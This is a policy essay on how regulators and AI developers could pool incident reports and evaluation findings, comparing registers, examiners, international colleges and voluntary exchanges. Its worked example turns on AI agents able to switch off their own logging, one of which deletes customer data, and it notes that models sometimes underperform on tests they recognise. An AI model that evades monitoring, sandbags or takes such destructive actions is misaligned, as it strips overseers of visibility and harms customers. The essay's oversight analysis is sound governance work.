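Trade secrets are the hardest case. Goldstein and Sapra mostly set them aside, because a bank's loss from revealing a secret is often a competitor's gain, so society may lose little overall. That reasoning holds for an AI secret that only gives one developer an advantage, but not for a method that would help every developer build dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic cited that risk as part of its case for redacting METR's November findings.

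Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest dividing reports by subject. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds its models. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive information about incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Several of the paper's writers worked at Google DeepMind, so at least some people inside a frontier lab thought that rivals could share near misses. They admit that the two categories can overlap, since a technique for controlling a model can also make it more capable. But A's logging fault would be among the information shared with all three groups.

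Fear of lawsuits justifies protecting a company's report, but not the facts in it. American hospitals can't hide a patient's original medical record by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. Similarly, B's customers should be able to obtain B's logs and sue over their deleted data, even if they can't quote B's confidential account of what went wrong. A statute could also let developers share their lawyers' analysis with regulators without waiving privilege, as US banks can.

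Security is a good reason to delay disclosure, as long as the delay has a limit. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Some AI faults may have no fix by then, and a regulator would have to share the details only with developers who can reduce the danger. The reports also need protection, because a central file of unrepaired faults would be an obvious target. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised the risks of leaks and of attacks on the reporting system.

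An agent's logs can contain customers' messages and other personal details, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that reports will have to comply with EU privacy law. Masking these details in the circulated copy is safer for learning than deleting the originals early. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, a minimum that may already be too short for investigating an attack that builds up slowly.

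Embarrassment deserves the least protection, because the wish to avoid it is much of why publication encourages companies to improve. But it is also part of the cost m in the simplified model, and a regulator that can't detect near misses may have to reduce m to hear about them. Leaving A's name out of the published account of a voluntary report therefore seems reasonable. It doesn't seem reasonable to give B the same anonymity after it has deleted customers' data, because those customers already know that something happened and have a right to know why.

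None of these reasons justifies a company's veto over sharing between regulators. A second regulator can keep A's secrets as well as the first if the law sets the same limits on both, and sharing a report confidentially need not cause a market reaction. The main drawback for A is that the second regulator may make demands of its own. If A expects those demands to add $1 million to the cost of reporting honestly, then at a 25% chance of detection the penalty needed to deter concealment rises from $6 million to $9 million, far below the $24 million needed when reports are published.

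A rule against basing fines on shared near-miss reports could remove much of even that increase. Like the FAA's rule, it should not cover accidents or crimes. The second regulator should still be free to investigate with its own powers.

A regulator may still have good reason to refuse another regulator's request. The other regulator might have poor computer security, a public-records law that would expose the report, or a government that wants the technology for itself. Officials can judge those risks case by case, after hearing A's objections. A shouldn't make the final decision, because it gains little if B learns about the fault and may lose business if anyone else does.

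## Designs for pooling AI incident and evaluation findings

If A doesn't make that decision, somebody else has to hold its report, look for a match and send the warning. Six broad designs could do this, and weak versions of several are already in use.

To compare them, suppose B would agree to disclose its July accident, because its customers know about it anyway, but A would keep its January near miss secret if it could. Suppose also that A's engineer wrote the fault down, and that a third developer, C, has the same fault and hasn't noticed. The best result is a warning to B before July, and the next best is a warning to C soon after B's accident. If instead A were willing to disclose and B were reluctant, every developer could have a warning in February, and B's reluctance would matter much less.

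Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic searched its own evaluation transcripts for break-ins after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). So one developer's account of a failure can lead another to look for the same thing within days, without a regulator's involvement. But OpenAI disclosed the attack after the victim had already gone public, and A's near miss has no victim who could do the same.

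### A sealed government register

A sealed register is an office that receives compulsory reports, keeps them confidential and publishes totals once a year. The systems in California, New York and Illinois come close, although their officials may pass reports to some other authorities. If the law covered near misses, A would have to report in January and B in July. The register's staff couldn't warn B in February, and only they could connect the two events after B reported. C would see only a line about two monitoring failures in the next annual summary.

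A's report arrives only if the law counts what happened as an incident. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have widened the definition in one way and narrowed it in another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, unlike the state laws, but left out a model's use of deception to get around controls or monitoring. That is the only part of the state definitions that might have covered A, so the draft could have covered near misses at other companies but not the one at A.

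In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four cosponsors, turned the core of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The July text, published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), limits catastrophic risk to harm "arising from a single incident", a condition missing from the June draft. If one fault caused forty accidents that each seriously injured two people, the 80 injuries might have counted together under the June wording, but not under July's. Forty accidents with one cause are the kind of pattern a register should reveal.

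Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a register that can also send warnings. A government clearinghouse would receive reports about the systems developers use internally and pass each one to a working group for that type of danger. Reportable signs of lost control would include attempts to avoid oversight, so A's fault would count even though it did no damage. The group would have plans ready for cutting off an agent's access, correcting deployments and disclosing the fault to others. Its members would come from government, universities and non-profits, along with engineers from the labs, who would serve in rotation and withdraw from cases involving their own company. If B's engineer were serving in January, B would hear about A's fault through that engineer. The rules would need to specify whether the engineer could act on it at B.

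The clearinghouse would rank reports partly by an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

potential damage = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. Suppose A's agent runs on a frontier model, with compute set at 1 and autonomy at 0.9, but only A's staff use it, so its reach is 0.02 and it scores 0.018. B's agent uses half the compute and is equally autonomous, but customers use it widely, so its reach is 0.4 and it scores 0.18. With these invented numbers, A's report, which could have prevented the accident, might get a tenth of the priority of B's report on the accident.

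Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models and have staff look for the same problem at several labs. The second safeguard can't help in January, when there is only one report. It would be better for staff to ask whether another developer could have the same fault each time they receive a report, however small the damage.

Mehta wants to begin with a voluntary pilot because neither of the Commerce Department bodies he has in mind has the power to require incident reports. During the pilot, A could choose not to report.

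### A de-identified pool for contributors

A non-profit could run the pool instead, removing names and sharing the results only with developers that contribute, as ORX does for banks' losses. A developer could still stay out, or join and leave out its most embarrassing near miss. The non-profit would find the omission only if someone had the right to check the developer's records.

In this case B submits its accident in August. C, if it is a member, reads the description and checks its own logs. A also reads it and recognises the fault from its own system, but says nothing, although only A can connect the two events. If A valued the other members' reports enough to contribute honestly, B could have had the warning by February. But in a pool of five developers, each member gets reports from only four other companies in exchange for its own.

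Industry support would be hard to build. Wei and Heim find that the existing public databases of AI incidents lack support from companies and often lack the details needed to learn from a failure. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database, one of the most prominent, come from civil society. They contrast these databases with an American directory of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. State, federal and industry engineers also developed the guidelines for reporting new failures. AI companies may be harder to enlist than dam owners because they compete to build the most capable systems.

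The bigger problem is that removing names does little with so few members. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Suppose every detail left in a report is true of half of all developers, for example that the agent worked only inside the company, or that the company wrote its own logging software. Suppose also that the details are independent of each other and that readers know which developers they fit. An outsider can identify the source if none of the other four developers matches every detail. With d details, the chance of that is:

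P(source identified) = (1 − 0.5^d)^4

A rival that knows it didn't file the report has only three others to rule out, so the exponent falls to 3.

| Details left in the report (illustrative) | Chance that an outsider can identify the source | Chance that a rival can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 13% |
| 2 | 32% | 42% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 4 | 77% | 82% |

A report with four such details would still fit about 250 of 4,000 banks, and narrowing the list to two would take around twelve details. An engineer at C would probably need three or four to recognise the fault.

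The pool could avoid some of this by circulating a check instead of an account of the incident. For example, it could ask members to test whether an agent, with its usual permissions, can stop the software that records its actions. This would share the useful part of company A's experience while revealing little about company A. It won't work for a failure that nobody understands well enough to turn into a test, and a check that arrives a week after company A had a visible outage may still identify it.

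### Resident examiners with common questions

Government examiners working inside each developer, with a legal right to its records, could ask every developer the same questions, as bank examiners do in a horizontal review. A can't refuse. Its examiner reads the engineer's note in January and tells a central team, which adds a question about gaps in logs to the next round. B and C get the question by spring, without learning who prompted it. The central team can connect A's fault with what examiners find at B, possibly before B has had an accident.

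This depends on A's examiner seeing why the note matters, which is hard for someone reading hundreds of notes. It also depends on having enough examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that requiring CAISI, the US testing body, to assess models before release would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every release.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

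Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, which is important for A, whose agent might never be released. Developers would also have to report incidents and would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

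Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. If one organisation examines one model and another examines a second, neither sees the faults in both. The regulator can connect those faults only if both organisations send it enough detail in a similar form. The same problem could arise sooner, because a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

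Hashim and colleagues compare the bills mainly by who would test models, who could block a release and when the powers would begin. For A and B, some less prominent clauses would matter more. The law would need to give evaluators a right to see internal logs and question staff. Congress would also have to specify whether the law merely exempts findings from public-records requests or forbids officials to disclose them. Finally, the law would need to expressly permit the regulator to share a finding with other developers and authorities without A's agreement.

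There is time to add such clauses, since Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking input. The delay before the law takes effect is harder to justify. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, examiners might arrive in mid-2028.

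### A college of AI authorities

Suppose company A reports a fault in its system to a British authority, and company B answers to an American one. The two regulators belong to a college of AI authorities. A can't stop the British authority from learning about the fault, so the question is whether the American authority can use that information.

Under originator consent, the British authority can refuse consent. It will probably ask A, and A will object. If the authority also relies on A's goodwill for access to models, as the UK AI Security Institute does, it has a reason to respect the objection. A would then regain much of the veto that the reporting law took away.

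Under sharing by default, the report would reach every member within, say, ten working days. Members could use it to warn developers unless the originating authority objected in writing for one of a few permitted reasons, such as an unrepaired security flaw. The main difference from originator consent is that a warning could go out even if a busy official didn't reply. Suppose authorities agree to 60% of requests, refuse 10% and never answer the other 30%. With those same responses, 60% of warnings would go out under originator consent and 90% under sharing by default.

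In the default version, the American authority could warn B in February and would recognise the fault if B later reported it. This version could fail if A chose to report to a country outside the college, or if a member with poor security leaked the file. Authorities might also start writing less down.

Members also have to describe failures in the same way. Mehta suggests that the EU's AI Office, the British institute and similar bodies each run a clearinghouse in their own territory, with a shared reporting format and agreements to recognise each other's work. His model is the Basel Committee's standards for bank supervisors.

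Authorities in countries with no frontier developer are the hardest to include. If evaluators found that a new model was unusually good at breaking into banks' software, finance authorities in these countries would want to know which software to repair, but the developer does not answer to them. Its home government may worry about leaks or want its own banks to repair their software first. Under originator consent, the foreign authorities can only ask for the findings, and they have little to offer in return. A default rule could at least give them a description of the weakness and a list of affected products, while the originating authority withheld the method of attack.

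### An independent investigator

An investigator of this kind starts from an accident, so it would open a case in July over B's lost data. It could compel B to hand over its logs and ask all other developers whether they had seen an agent do the same thing. A would have to answer, so the investigator could connect the two events by the autumn and publish on a date that no company could change. The report would warn C but come too late for B, because in January there had been no accident to investigate.

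The obvious American model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the 1974 Trans World crash near Dulles. The Board can subpoena evidence but doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it does pilots. The law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Its final reports often take more than a year, but it can issue urgent recommendations much sooner.

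An AI investigator would need that last power too, or the fixed delay would do some harm. If B's accident happened on 1 July and the investigator could publish nothing for 180 days, C would have to wait until the end of December for the findings. A private alert to all developers within 30 days would solve most of this, and the investigator could publish the full account once they had time to make repairs.

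Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a narrower kind of inquiry, a public review that would follow a serious outcome or a credible sign that a company's process had failed. The second trigger might cover a near miss like A's. Reviewers would ask whether the company had disclosed the evidence, stated its uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They would not fault a company for a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but they would fault it if managers had ignored a warning without giving a reason.

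To make such reviews possible, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record every consequential decision before acting on it, including the name of the person who made it. A supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary. A company could withhold the contents for a stated reason and period, but could not hide that the record existed. If OpenAI had kept such records, its June records would have included the name of whoever was responsible for letting the hacking tests continue after the alert. METR and Redwood's agreement kept them from examining questions like who was responsible.

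### A voluntary exchange among companies

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement is an exchange of this kind. If A were willing to share, this would be the fastest of the designs, because A's engineers could call B's the week they found the fault. But A is unwilling, so it shares nothing in January. B tells the others in August and C checks its logs, but again only A knows that the same thing has happened twice.

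In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called companies' recent transparency commitments a step forward, but wrote that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups asked for mandatory, independent audits instead.

Fear of breaking competition law is one reason companies may not share information with rivals, and Congress may remove it. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reported in June that a draft federal AI bill would extend that law through fiscal 2035, after political objections had helped delay a long-term renewal. In July the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill that would let AI developers share information about security threats and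 coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour.

That bill is aimed largely at distillation attacks, in which a foreign competitor copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. A's agent wasn't a foreign adversary, and a cautious lawyer might doubt that a logging fault was the kind of security threat the sponsors had in mind. Congress could remove that doubt by naming failures of control in the bill. This would help companies that want to share information but are afraid to, though it wouldn't make A want to share.

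Even so, a voluntary exchange may be a worthwhile start. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the supervised institutions, and statutes made it binding only later.

### What evaluation findings need

Each of these bodies could pool evaluation findings as well as incident reports, which record that something happened. Findings are harder to compare because they usually measure how often something happens under certain conditions, and they mean little unless those conditions are known.

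Suppose a model switches off its logs in 2% of attempts. One evaluator gives it a single attempt at each task and reports a rate of 2%. Another gives it 50 attempts at each task and reports how often it switched off its logs at least once, which is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If a pool stored only the two percentages, readers could mistake them for results from two very different models. The pool also needs to record the number of attempts, the instructions, the tools and permissions the agent had, and how the evaluator decided that an attempt counted.

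Findings of no failures need the same care. If an evaluator sees no failures in 50 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 600 times. With 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, or ten failures a day. Mehta also cites evidence that models sometimes underperform on tests they recognise, so a pool should record any sign that the model recognised the test.

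Evaluators also differ in what they can see. Mehta suggests measuring how thoroughly people have tested a model by adding up each evaluator's hours, multiplied by one weight for independence and another for access. His provisional access weights run from 0.2 for someone who can only send the model questions to 1 for someone with full access to its internals. Before the independence weighting, 200 hours of testing would count as 40 hours at the lowest access level and 200 at the highest.

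The weights are useful as a warning against counting raw hours, but a single total hides the type of access an evaluator had. A thousand hours of sending questions would count the same as 200 with full access, though no amount of questioning would reveal a weakness in A's logging software. A pool should therefore record the hours and the type of access separately. It might also record what the evaluator asked for and didn't get.

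Pooled findings can also be hard to compare because a developer may change a model several times under one name, or give an internal version a code name that means nothing outside the company. If an evaluator finds a fault in developer A's model in March and another finds no such fault in May, the pool's users need to know whether A repaired the fault or the May evaluator tested a different version. A permanent identifier for each checkpoint would settle this without revealing how A trained it.

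According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to monitor how far AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Tracking this over time would require keeping some tests the same for years. To stop companies from training models to pass them, CAISI would probably have to keep part of each test secret and replace the rest gradually, running old and new versions side by side for a while.

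Finally, a pool has to restrict dangerous details. It could let everyone read the behaviour, the conditions and the result, and give the working method only to named engineers who need it for repairs. Public descriptions also need care because developers train models on text from the internet, and a detailed account of how an agent evaded its monitor could teach later models to do the same.

### Cost, capture and theft

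The cost of a new oversight body, a common objection to creating one, looks small for frontier AI. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half staff eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks for one subject at one company. Two such reviews a year at each of five developers would occupy about six people full-time. Six resident examiners at each developer, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would add 30, for a total of 36, as many staff as the EU's enforcement unit had in August. A levy on the developers could pay for this, just as fees from the banks it supervises already fund the OCC.

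The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are so few labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That seems right for now. Hiring government assessors will be harder than funding the work, because people who can recognise a subtle fault in an agent's logs can earn far more at the companies they would examine.

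That also makes capture likely. Examiners who hope to work for A, or who have shared an office with A's staff for two years, may come to see its faults as normal. Companies can also weaken an oversight body before it exists. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked federal bill, which Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

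Rotating examiners between developers would reduce the risk of capture and help them notice shared faults. After an accident, an independent investigator could examine the regulator's conduct, as the inspectors general did for bank supervisors. The regulator could also publish, every few months, the questions it had asked, the number of faults it had found at more than one developer and the number of warnings it had sent. If A and B both had accidents in a year when the regulator sent no warnings, people would then know to ask why.

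Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want access to a central register of AI faults. But much of the danger comes from unfixed faults, and there may be few of these at any moment. If the register received 30 dangerous faults a year and each took 60 days to fix, about five would be open at a time. Its operators could keep those five on computers with no outside connection and let only a handful of people read them. Faults that have a fix would still need protection, because some developers will be slow to install it.

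Another option is for each authority to keep its own reports and centralise only an index of the fault type, date and authority for each one. Staff who notice two similar entries can then ask for both reports. This makes matching slower, and it fails if two authorities classify the same fault differently.

Spreading the reports across authorities isn't obviously safer. If each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and ten authorities hold one, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10%. The risk of insider leaks grows in the same way. A college that shares by default should therefore send short descriptions to all its members and full reports only to those that ask for them and can protect them.

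### Combining the designs

In the table, A would still refuse disclosure and B would agree, and the laws behind the register and the college cover near misses.

| Design | What enters | Who can refuse | Who can connect A and B | Who gets a warning | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed register | Both reports | No company | The register's staff | Nobody, beyond an annual total | Staff can see the match but can't use it |
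| De-identified pool | B's report | Any member | Only A | C, if it contributes | A withholds; readers guess the source |
| Resident examiners | A's records, then B's | No company | The central team | B and C, through questions | An examiner misses the point; too few staff |
| College, originator consent | Both reports | The authority that supplied the report | Members that have both | B and C, if that authority agrees | A's objection returns through its authority |
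| College, sharing by default | Both reports | The authority that supplied the report, for listed reasons | Any member | B and C | Leaks; reports that go to non-members |
| Independent investigator | B's evidence, then A's | No company | The investigator | C, after B's accident | Nothing starts until somebody gets hurt |
| Voluntary exchange | B's account | Any member | Only A | C, if it is a member | A says nothing |

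In these basic forms, only the resident examiners and the college that shares by default could reliably warn B before July even if A objected. Both need new law and work better when combined with the other designs.

The most useful pairing is a register with examiners. Examiners can use the reports to decide what to ask about, which is the main difficulty with a common questionnaire. A register's main weakness is that developers may fail to report something, and examiners can find what was left out. The register would also need permission to send developers a check to run or an alert that doesn't name the company involved. That is a small legal change compared with creating an inspectorate, and states could make it first because they already have the registers.

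A voluntary exchange could feed the same register if companies had to send the register a copy of every warning they gave each other. Some would then warn their rivals less, but an FAA-style limit on fines should keep most of them participating. Once a register can send alerts, a separate pool for contributors adds less. A pool may still suit smaller developers and the businesses that run agents, because a contributor would be easier to keep anonymous in a larger group.

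Findings reported through several channels can easily end up scattered. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, and that sharing information between systems becomes important once an industry has more than one. They describe a proposal for a federated arrangement, in which government, industry and non-profits keep their own systems but use a single reporting standard. For AI, reports under that standard should at least record how a failure happened and what damage it did.

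With all of these measures in place, the case might go as follows. A's engineer finds the gap in January, and A must report it. The register's staff turn the report into a check, and in February examiners ask every developer to run it. B finds that its agent has permission to stop its own logging and removes that permission. Through the college, authorities abroad send the same check to the developers they supervise. If B does the check carelessly and still loses its customers' data in July, an investigator finds out why and warns C within a month.

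All of that depends on an engineer happening to look at the right log. If nobody at A had noticed, there would have been no report, and B's best hope would have been an examiner who tested whether every developer's agents would switch off their logs when given the chance.
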